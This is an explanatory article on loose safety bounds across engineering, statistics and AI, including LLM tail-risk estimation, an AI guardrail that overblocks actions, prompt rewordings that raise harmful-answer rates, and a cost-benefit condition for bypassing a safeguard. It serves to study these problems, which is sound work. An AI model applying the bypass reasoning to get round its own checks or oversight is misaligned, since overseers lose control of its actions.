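# Loose safety bounds: how organisations respond when assurance is too conservative to use

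## What a safety bound is and when it is loose

A safety bound is an upper limit on how badly a system can fail. It may apply to a failure rate, an amount of damage or a delay, and people may prove it, estimate it from tests or adopt it as a design rule. Organisations use safety bounds because they can rarely observe the risk itself before they have to act. For example, a regulator must decide whether to license an aircraft before anyone knows how often it will crash.

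If a machine injures one user in a million, the statement "it injures fewer than one user in a hundred" is correct but a poor guide to how dangerous the machine is. A bound this far from the true value is called loose, while one close to it is tight, and the distance between the bound and the true value is the slack. Slack matters because people have to act on the bound. In spaceflight, medicine and artificial intelligence, their responses have ranged from strict obedience to disconnecting the alarm. The reasons for these responses are hard to separate, since cost, schedule and competition often encourage the same responses as looseness does.

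Bounds are one part of assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under the standard, a claim limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "This pump fails in fewer than 1% of uses" is therefore only part of a claim. It leaves out how sure the manufacturer is, how many years the figure holds for, and whether it covers a pump that somebody has dropped.

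### A proved limit, a statistical limit and an engineering factor

The computer that controls a car's anti-lock brakes has to finish each calculation before a deadline, so its designers want to know the longest time the program can take, called the worst-case execution time. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that analysts usually cannot find this time exactly, because a program has too many possible inputs and starting states to test. Analysts instead calculate a time that no run can exceed. If the deadline is 10 milliseconds and the analysis proves that the program never needs more than 8, the program will meet its deadline whether its true worst case is 7.9 milliseconds or 5. The proof also covers runs that nobody has tested.

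A statistical limit is calculated from the number of events observed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. The risk in such a series may still be above zero. If the true risk per operation is p, the chance of n operations in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n when n is above about 30. After 300 operations without a complication, the surgeon can say with 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1%. This is weaker than a proof because, according to the website Decision Science News, only about 95% of upper bounds calculated this way should lie above the true probability.

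The engineering safety factor is older and cruder. A designer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes multiplies by a factor of 1.5 and makes the beam strong enough for 15, in effect assuming that no heavier load will come. Under the US airworthiness rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, aeroplane designers normally apply the same factor to the structural loads they calculate. The helicopter rules in the eCFR apply it to the highest loads expected in service, which are already well above the average.

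The beam also shows how a safety margin differs from slack. A safety margin is an allowance that somebody deliberately leaves between the expected load and the limit, here 5 tonnes. If the heaviest load in the beam's whole life turns out to be 11 tonnes, the slack is 4 tonnes. The designer chose the margin and can read it off the drawings, whereas the slack depends on a fact that nobody knew when the drawings were made final. (Some engineers use "margin" more narrowly. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reserves it for allowances that designers add, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and keeps "factor" for those they multiply.)

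### When a bound leads to a refusal

Let p be the true risk of a system, U the upper bound on that risk, and T the acceptance threshold, the highest risk the organisation will tolerate. The organisation puts the system into use if U is at or below T, and otherwise refuses it. Suppose a medical device has a threshold of one serious failure per hundred uses (T = 1%) and had no failures in its trials. U is then 3 divided by the number of trials.

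| Outcome | True risk p | Failure-free trials | Bound U | Threshold T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe device accepted | 0.2% | 600 | 0.5% | 1% | Accept |
| Dangerous device refused | 3% | 60 | 5% | 1% | Refuse |
| Safe device refused | 0.2% | 60 | 5% | 1% | Refuse |

The two refusals differ only in the value of p, which the organisation doesn't know. The safe device produces sixty clean trials about 89% of the time, but the dangerous device also does so about 16% of the time, which is too often to dismiss. An organisation with this record therefore cannot tell whether it has kept a dangerous device or a good one from patients. If the device is in fact safe, patients go without it even though the rule worked as intended and nobody made a mistake.

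More trials help, but not reliably. The manufacturer needs 300 trials without a failure to bring U down to 1%. A device with a true risk of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, has only about a 55% chance of no failures in 300 trials. A single failure raises U to about 1.6%, and the organisation refuses the device again.

A loose bound causes a problem only when T falls between p and U. If the threshold had been 10%, the loose bound of 5% would have been good enough. An analysis that is adequate for one decision can therefore be useless for a stricter one. If p lies above T while U lies below it, the organisation accepts a dangerous device. A valid proof rules this out, but a 95% limit only makes it uncommon. A device whose risk is slightly over 1% still has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure and being accepted.

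### Why the slack usually stays hidden

Users of a bound seldom learn how loose it was. Thoft-Christensen observes in his course notes *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (2007) that engineers generally do not know the real reserves of strength in buildings, because most buildings never collapse. A refused system is even harder to learn from, because it never goes into service and so builds up no record.

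Testing can sometimes show the most the slack could be. If the longest measured run took 5 milliseconds and the proved limit is 6 milliseconds, the true worst case lies between the two, so the slack is at most 1 millisecond. Graydon and Bate (2013), in *Realistic Safety Cases for the Timing of Systems*, report that practitioners consider a proved limit within 20% of the longest measured time very good, and that on processors with complicated memory the overestimate can exceed 100%. Even when the gap is that large, we can't tell how much of it is slack, because the tests may have missed a slower run that came closer to the proved limit.

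Part of what looks like slack in an engineering safety factor is protection against the analysis being wrong. According to Hansson, standard accounts give safety factors five jobs. They cover loads higher than foreseen and materials worse than foreseen, both of which engineers can often describe with probabilities. They also cover an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, ways of failing that nobody has thought of, and human error. Engineers have no good probabilities for the last three, and a calculation cannot easily correct for the chance that it is mistaken. Margin that seems unnecessary for every known load may therefore be the only protection against an unknown one. Extra margin also has disadvantages. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives the example of trees, where a thick stem withstands storms but a tree that grows one may lose the competition for light to taller,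 thinner neighbours.

### Soundness and tightness

A method is sound if the true value never exceeds its bound when the stated assumptions hold. For a statistical limit, the true value may exceed the bound, but no more often than the stated 5%. Wilhelm and colleagues list soundness and precision as separate criteria for judging a timing tool. TUHH's *WCET Basics*, a university introduction to the subject, likewise treats safeness and the distance between the bound and the true worst case as separate requirements.

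A bound can be sound without being tight, or tight without being sound. "The brake program finishes within an hour" is sound but too loose to be useful. The longest time measured in testing may be very close to the true worst case but still below it, which makes it tight but unsound. People who work with a loose bound notice the refused products, idle machines and needless alarms week after week, whereas an unsound bound may give no sign until there is an accident. People therefore learn much more about looseness than about unsoundness from daily experience.

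Tightening a bound can make it unsound, because a tighter bound often needs an extra assumption. Thoft-Christensen describes a column that holds up several floors, each with a known maximum load. Adding up the maxima gives a sound bound on what the column must bear. Suppose each floor is fully loaded only 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the loads change every hour. With six floors, the probability that all of them reach their maximum together at any time in fifty years is about one in a million. He calls it irrational and uneconomic to design for that event, and on those figures he is right. However, the lower design load depends on the assumption that the floors are loaded independently. If all the tenants hold parties on New Year's Eve, that assumption fails and the sum of the maxima is the better number to use.

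The loosest bounds are vacuous, meaning that they rule out nothing of practical interest. The usual example comes from machine learning, where theorists try to bound how often a trained neural network will err on data it has not seen. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard methods often give bounds above 100%, which are true of any network because no error rate can exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines "non-vacuous" as non-trivial and "offering actual predictive power". Newer methods do much better. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) obtained informative bounds for 30 image-recognition networks, including a large one with a measured error of 0.2 and a bound of 0.3. That bound is tight enough for a buyer who will tolerate an error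 of 0.35, but a buyer whose limit is 0.25 must refuse the network, even though it probably meets that limit.

A bound also differs from a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, on the statistics of events that have not yet happened, warns that cautious 95% bounds may backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". To compare two treatments, an analyst needs the likely risk of each, with its uncertainty. Comparing their upper limits may favour one treatment merely because its trial was larger.

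### Bounds that operate while the system runs

Most of the bounds described so far support a single decision, taken before the system goes into use, but a warning system makes the same comparison repeatedly during operation. Suppose a car's collision warning can misjudge a distance by up to 5 metres. If it must never sound too late, its makers have to set it to sound 5 metres early. This cautious setting gives an upper bound on the danger at each moment, and the slack in that bound causes false alarms, which are warnings given when there is no danger. In the terms used above, a false alarm occurs when p is below T but U is above it.

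Some safeguards intervene as well as warn. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that sit between a machine and its main controller. In one design, engineers work out beforehand a set of states they can show to be safe, and the filter takes over or adjusts the commands when the machine is about to leave that set. If the set leaves out states that are actually safe, the filter interferes with harmless manoeuvres.

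Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a safeguard of this type for AI systems. Before each action, their guardrail takes the highest probability of harm given by any theory of the world that remains plausible given the data, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. They tested it in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and too large a reward sets off an explosion that ends the game. Because they had written the game, they knew the true probability of harm and could directly measure the gap between it and the bound, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

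The guardrail blocked almost every action when it counted many theories as plausible, so the agent rarely blew up but earned very little. When it counted only the likeliest theories, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. A simpler version of the bound could exceed 1, which is vacuous because no probability is greater than 1. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution among the open problems to solve before their theorems can lead to a working safeguard.

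The trigger for such a safeguard need not equal the risk its owner is willing to accept. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) distinguishes the trigger for withholding a single answer from the limit on added risk over the whole period of use. The designers set the trigger low to allow for errors in the estimate of harm, while choosing the limit is a value judgement. An operator who sees only the trigger may assume that a blocked answer is dangerous, when the designers meant only that they could not rule out danger. Withholding an answer can also carry risks, and the paper notes that such situations need a separate analysis.

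### The possible responses

If an organisation's bound exceeds its threshold, it can comply by holding the system back or by making it safer until the bound passes. It can also discount the result on the grounds that the method usually overstates risk. Operators can ignore a warning or switch off the safeguard that produces it, and managers can substitute weaker evidence for the bound. Whoever owns the rule can change it, for instance by raising the threshold T. Analysts can tighten the bound with better data or methods, which is the only one of these responses that reduces the slack. Whether it is better not to comply depends on the consequences of wrongly refusing a safe system and of wrongly accepting an unsafe one.

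## Why safety bounds come out loose

Safety bounds come out loose for four main reasons. Testers may have run too few trials. Several specialists may each have added caution to the same calculation. An analysis may allow for combinations of events that cannot happen together, or it may assume the worst possible input or attacker. A bound can be loose for all four reasons, and its users see only the final number.

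### Too few trials

As in the surgeons' example, the upper limit on the risk p after n independent trials without a failure is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α, where α is 5% for that level of confidence, gives the exact limit:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5%, ten trials without a failure give an upper limit of 26%, a hundred give 3% and a thousand give 0.3%. The shortcut 3/n works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n.

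If some of the trials fail, analysts can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, of which this formula is the simplest case. Its upper end is the value of p at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have probability α, and its lower end is the value at which that number or more would have probability α. An analyst who wants both ends to hold together with 95% confidence sets α to 2.5% for each, which raises the upper limit after no failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n. Statisticians call the interval exact because they calculate it directly from the binomial formula and it contains the true value at least as often as stated.

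When testing produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends only on the number of trials. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials and one that fails once in a billion may both get through 1,000 trials without a failure, and both would receive a limit of 0.3%. That limit is six times the first system's true failure rate and three million times the second's.

For a machine that runs continuously, analysts count hours instead of trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), which falls to about 5% when λt is 3. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails at most once per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine would take about 342,000 years to run that long.

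In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a civil aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft systems, which they do not think unreasonable. For any one system, the limit leaves about a 10% chance of even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those figures imply that the whole fleet flies roughly 100 million hours, and a test to demonstrate the limit would have to last thirty times as long.

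In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli published a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A single computer that just met the target would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With ten computers tested side by side, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and testers can rarely afford to run more than ten of these systems.

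Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding such a long test. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program usually fails less often after each repair. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% between the first and the sixth repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

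The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers could confirm independence at the required level only by watching for shared failures, which would take as long as the original test.

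Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli show that if a computer receives one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they can check the same target in about 16 months. This does not help with flight-control computers, which receive ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli describe the result as a "terrible bind" in which engineers must either relax the requirement or give up showing by experiment that a system meets it.

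Different statistical methods give much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a program run without failure. After t failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running for another t hours before it fails. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to expect a median life of a billion more. A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. If a company has built ten products by the same method and all ten met the target, the calculated chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11 in 12.

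Software with a loose safety bound may still be safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some complex products have proved extremely reliable once many copies were in use. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage in January 1990. Their makers could not have shown this by testing beforehand.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their basic message still valid after two decades. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results were only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that marked each answer right or wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, whereas the requirement for Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor, had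 been once in ten million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

### Caution added at every step

Many risk estimates are products of several uncertain numbers. To estimate how much harm a gas leak could do to someone living beside a factory, engineers might multiply the amount released, the concentration it produces at the fence, the length of exposure, the person's breathing rate and the person's sensitivity to the gas. A different specialist supplies each number, and each chooses the 95th percentile, a cautious value that the true one will exceed only once in 20 cases. The product of these five values is far more cautious than a 95th percentile estimate of the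 harm.

If the five factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve, and each logarithm has the same standard deviation σ, then the 95th percentile of each logarithm lies 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so an estimate that sets every factor at its 95th percentile lies 5 × 1.645σ, or 8.22σ, above the median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × σ, or 2.24σ, because high values of some factors tend to coincide with ordinary or low values of others. The estimate is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above the median, a level that the true product exceeds about once in 8,500 cases.

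The table shows how quickly the excess grows if the 95th percentile of each factor is twice its median. The second and third columns are multiples of the product's median.

| Number of factors | Every factor at its 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the product | How often the product exceeds the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 | 1 in 460 |
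| 5 | 32 | 4.7 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.0 | 1 in 10 million |

With five factors, the estimate is almost seven times the true 95th percentile. Nobody chose the resulting standard of one in 8,500; each specialist can defend their own value, and the excess appears only when someone multiplies the five together.

This result assumes that the five factors are independent. If they all rose and fell together, the product would exceed the cautious estimate once in 20 cases, and the estimate would have no excess caution. Some other patterns of dependence could make the product exceed the estimate more often, but never in more than a quarter of cases, because at least one factor has to exceed its own 95th percentile. An engineer who doesn't know how the factors are related therefore has some reason to keep the high estimate, as with the column in the previous section, which supports floors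 that might all be full on the same night.

Caution can also make the acceptance threshold stricter than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers who must set a reliability target for a computer before they know how its failures would affect the plant around it. Prudent engineers set the target higher than the plant may need, which lowers the acceptable likelihood of failure. If the computer's assessors then add caution of their own, they raise the upper bound on that likelihood, and a good computer becomes more likely to miss the target.

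### Combinations that cannot occur

Analysts cover every possible run of a program by grouping the runs and reasoning about each group as a whole. Grouping discards information about which events can occur in the same run, so the resulting bound may describe a run that could never happen.

A small program in a car might read the speed and then filter the sensor data, using a thorough filter that takes 6 milliseconds if the speed is above 50 km/h and a quick one that takes 1 millisecond otherwise. It then runs a 5-millisecond self-test if the speed is below 20 km/h, or a brief 1-millisecond check otherwise.

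| Speed | Filter | Test or check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 km/h | 1 ms | 5 ms | 6 ms |
| 20 to 50 km/h | 1 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| Above 50 km/h | 6 ms | 1 ms | 7 ms |
| No possible speed | 6 ms | 5 ms | 11 ms |

The true worst case is 7 milliseconds, but a simple analysis adds up the slower branch of each decision and gives 11, even though those branches can never all run together. If the deadline is 10 milliseconds, the engineers must reject a program that would always have met it. Wilhelm and colleagues call paths that can never run infeasible, and note that tools can remove some of them by tracking how the conditions are related. Checking every path separately soon becomes impractical, since a program with 30 yes-or-no decisions can have about a billion paths.

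The processor's cache, a small and fast store beside it, causes a similar problem. Suppose two pieces of code, A and B, use the same table of data. Each takes 2 milliseconds if it has to fetch the table from main memory, but half a millisecond if the table is already in the cache. When B runs straight after A, the table is already there, so together they take at most 2.5 milliseconds. Adding their separate worst cases gives 4 milliseconds. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, early methods added times in this way, which worked on simple processors but is imprecise on modern ones, where the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude.

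A sound analysis can treat data as cached only if it is certain to be in the cache, whatever the program did before. Analysts also can't save effort by following only the slower outcome at each step. Wilhelm and colleagues report that on one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor then fetched other instructions that it turned out not to need. Analysts therefore have to consider both outcomes, which increases the number of cases they must group together.

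Proofs about neural networks become loose in the same way. A neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. In interval propagation, analysts pass a range of values through the network instead of a single value and record the lowest and highest result each neuron could produce. Consider a network with one input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

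- The first neuron computes max(0, x), which lies between 0 and 1.
- The second neuron computes max(0, 1 − x), which also lies between 0 and 1.
- The output is the sum of the two.

The output is always exactly 1, because when one neuron's value rises, the other's falls by the same amount. Interval propagation gives a range from 0 to 2, even though an output of 2 would require x to be 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second at the same time. If an output above 1.5 is dangerous, the analysts cannot certify this network from this range, although its output never goes above 1.

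Later layers can magnify the error. Suppose another neuron subtracts 1 from this output and multiplies the result by 10. Its true value is always 0, but the computed interval runs up to 10. Analysts can tighten the bounds by splitting the input range. Analysing x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately lowers the upper limit on the first output from 2 to 1.5, and using four pieces lowers it to 1.25. This takes little computation for one input, but halving the range of each of a thousand inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

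Exact methods avoid the slack but take a lot of computing time. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that an exact count of the dangerous inputs took hours for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, and had not finished after 24 hours for slightly larger ones. Today's language models are vastly larger, so their developers cannot use exact counting, and interval bounds would widen across many more layers.

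### Worst-case inputs and attackers

Every bound rests on assumptions about how people will use the system, and analysts must decide how to treat cases in which an assumption fails. Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple conservative rule that counts every violation of the assumption as a system failure. Suppose a braking system fails once in a million uses when its sensors are clean, and the sensors are dirty in one use in a thousand. The rule gives a bound of about one failure in a thousand uses. If dirty sensors in fact cause a failure only one time in a hundred, the true risk is about 11 in a million. The bound is then about 90 times too high because the analysts don't know how often dirty sensors cause a failure.

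For a language model, the uncertain input is the wording of the question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely several models were to answer harmful questions, then had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. A bound that covers every wording must be at least 19%, so it greatly overstates the risk from someone who uses the original words.

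A bound based on the worst wording of a prompt is loose for ordinary users, who rarely hit on that wording. It may be close to the truth for an attacker who can try many wordings and will look for the worst one. Developers sometimes search for the worst case with automated methods that keep adjusting a prompt until the model misbehaves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that these searches can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. The searches can also miss real dangers by looking among the wrong kinds of prompt, so a frightening result does not show that the developers have overestimated the risk.

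### Bounds and estimates for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so a prompt that leads to a thousand refusals may still lead to a harmful answer on the next attempt. Analysts cannot list all the possible answers, so they have to sample them, which brings back the problem of too few trials.

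In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to this problem. In one experiment they asked Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each setting of the model. They saw no harmful answers, but the upper limit on the probability of one was still about 26%, which corresponds to only a dozen answers by the formula for clean records. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, the limit was between 4% and 5%, which corresponds to 70 to 95 answers.

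The interval gives a real but narrow guarantee. It holds with 95% confidence for one prompt, one model and one setting, so a different prompt would need a new set of samples. It also covers only the chosen test of harm, which in these two experiments was whether the answer contained any of three chemical names. With the same sampling method, an analyst would need 368 answers with none of these names to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and about 3.7 million to bring it down to one in a million.

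Nazeri and colleagues also devised a lower bound on the risk. Their program searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches that look harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true risk cannot be smaller than this total, and the result does not depend on a confidence level. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. For Phi-4, the highest lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. The true probability of a harmful answer therefore lay between that figure and about 26%, a range too wide to guide any decision about release.

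Levy and Perl propose certificates for high-risk AI systems along the lines of aircraft certification. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer would then test the system in four steps:

1. Take a typical input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies.
2. Record how strongly the network favours its best wrong answer for each copy.
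3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after rescaling them, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add an allowance for sampling error.

The third step reduces the number of samples needed by fitting a curve to ordinary scores and extending it to events that nobody has seen. The guarantee holds only if the curve is right. Levy and Perl report that scores from language models often fail the check when the altered copies contain random typing errors. In one such case, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure, but without a formal guarantee. An error of that size is more than a million times larger than a target of one in a billion.

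The allowance in the fourth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent measurements between 0 and 1, however they are distributed. That generality makes it very loose for rare events. To show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, the inequality requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, whereas the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative" and acknowledge that developers might abandon models that are safe enough because they cannot certify them. They illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake but did not certify a real system.

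Two other groups estimated the risk instead of bounding it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to use a small test to predict how a model would behave with many more users. For each test question, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, then extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

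When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecast for the riskiest question was too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts cannot replace a bound. They also rely on future users asking the same kinds of question as the testers did. The method takes little computation when developers can read the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model, but to judge whole answers in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 to 500 answers to each question.

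Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a single question. They altered the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the original gives it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right result on average. With 500 to 1,000 samples, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

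In a test of five small models on 313 harmful questions, Llama 3.1 responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its single most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The estimation method requires access to the model's internal values and a second model to judge the answers, and the judge can be wrong. If the unsafe version of the model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

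Angell and colleagues estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4, when asked, would explain how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Ten thousand answers without such an explanation would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher. If the estimate is right, that limit is extremely loose. But rewording the question raised the estimated risk to 15 in 10,000, five times the limit for the original wording.

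## When ignoring or bypassing a loose bound pays

Whether to act on a cautious warning depends on how likely the danger is once the warning has sounded, and on how the cost of responding compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a machine is dangerous on 1 occasion in 1,000. Its alarm sounds on 99% of the dangerous occasions and on 5% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 occasions, the results would be:

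| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are right, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

If responding costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average when 0.019 × L is greater than C, or when L is more than about 51 times C. An operator who can stop the machine for $100 should do so if the accident would cost $20,000, but not if it would cost $3,000.

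Although most alarms are false, danger is 19 times as likely as before when the alarm sounds, and the chance falls to about 1 in 95,000 when it doesn't. Perfect detection would barely raise the 2% chance that an alarm is true. Cutting false alarms from 5% of safe occasions to 1% would raise it to 9%, and responding would then be worthwhile whenever L was more than 11 times C. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise argues that car collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the system is sensitive and seldom sounds without cause.

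People are not necessarily right to ignore alarms that are mostly false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the losses in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the villagers should run to help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the boy raises the alarm only in those cases, up to 90% of his alarms could be false and the villagers should still respond.

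### The bypass condition

Someone who can get round a safeguard has more to weigh than the danger. Bypassing it pays for that person if

G > dF + rH

where G is the gain from the bypass, d is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. The last term is the harm the person expects, made up of the risk r that they believe the bypass creates and the harm H that they would suffer in an accident. Engineers weigh similar things when they score the incentives to defeat machine guards.

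Suppose a foreman can save $200 by skipping the inspection of a crane. The chance of getting caught is 1% and the fine is $5,000, so the expected penalty is $50. The official bound on the risk of an accident after a skipped inspection is 1 in 1,000, and an accident would cost the foreman $500,000. If the foreman believes the bound, the expected cost of an accident is $500, and skipping the inspection costs $550 in total. But a foreman who thinks the bound is ten times too high expects an accident cost of only $50. Skipping then costs $100 in total, which is less than the $200 it saves.

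The foreman may be right that the bound is loose and still make a choice that is bad for other people. If an accident would do $5 million of total harm, mostly to the workers under the crane, then at a risk of 1 in 10,000 skipping saves $200 but adds $500 of expected harm. Skipping pays for the foreman at any risk below 3 in 10,000, but the saving exceeds the total expected harm only when the risk is below 1 in 25,000.

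The foreman may also be wrong about how loose the bound is, even after 200 skipped inspections without an accident. If the risk were exactly at the bound of 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would still be 82%. By the 3/n rule, 200 trials without an accident give an upper limit of 1.5%, which is 15 times the bound the foreman has dismissed.

An employer can change the foreman's decision without persuading them that the bound is accurate. A fine of $25,000 would raise the expected penalty to $250, and the foreman would inspect the crane whatever they believed about the risk. Penalties can also make people too obedient. An official who will be blamed if an approved medical device kills someone, but gets no credit for the patients it saves, has good reason to enforce a bound that everybody knows is loose.

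### Discounting and padding

If users discount a bound, the people who publish it may be tempted to pad it. Suppose an official believes that a risk is 1% but publishes 2% because he wants users to behave as if it were 2%. Users learn that the official doubles the estimates and start halving them. The official then has to publish 4% to get the same behaviour, and this stops working when users learn to divide by four.

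Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled a similar exchange. A sender knows the true value of something and wants the receiver to believe it is higher, but faces a penalty that grows with the exaggeration. In the equilibria Kartik studied, the sender almost always exaggerates and the receiver corrects for it. Neither can easily stop, because the receiver would take an honest report for an exaggerated one and mark it down. The penalty limits the exaggeration. But the scale has a top, and senders with high values cluster there, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. If safety ratings worked this way, users could still decode the ratings of minor hazards but could not pick out the worst ones. Kartik's main example is stockbrokers' recommendations, where the sender has a financial reason to exaggerate.

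In laboratory experiments, advisers have padded their estimates and the people they advised have discounted them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain asked some students to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look, with advice from others who had examined it closely. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested $20.16 on average if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough, and their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who did not know. In a second experiment, with houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000, disclosing the incentive raised the average suggestion from $236,137 to $255,394.

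Cain gives two explanations for the higher suggestions. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Only the first is padding in the sense used here, and the experiments do not show how much of the increase it explains.

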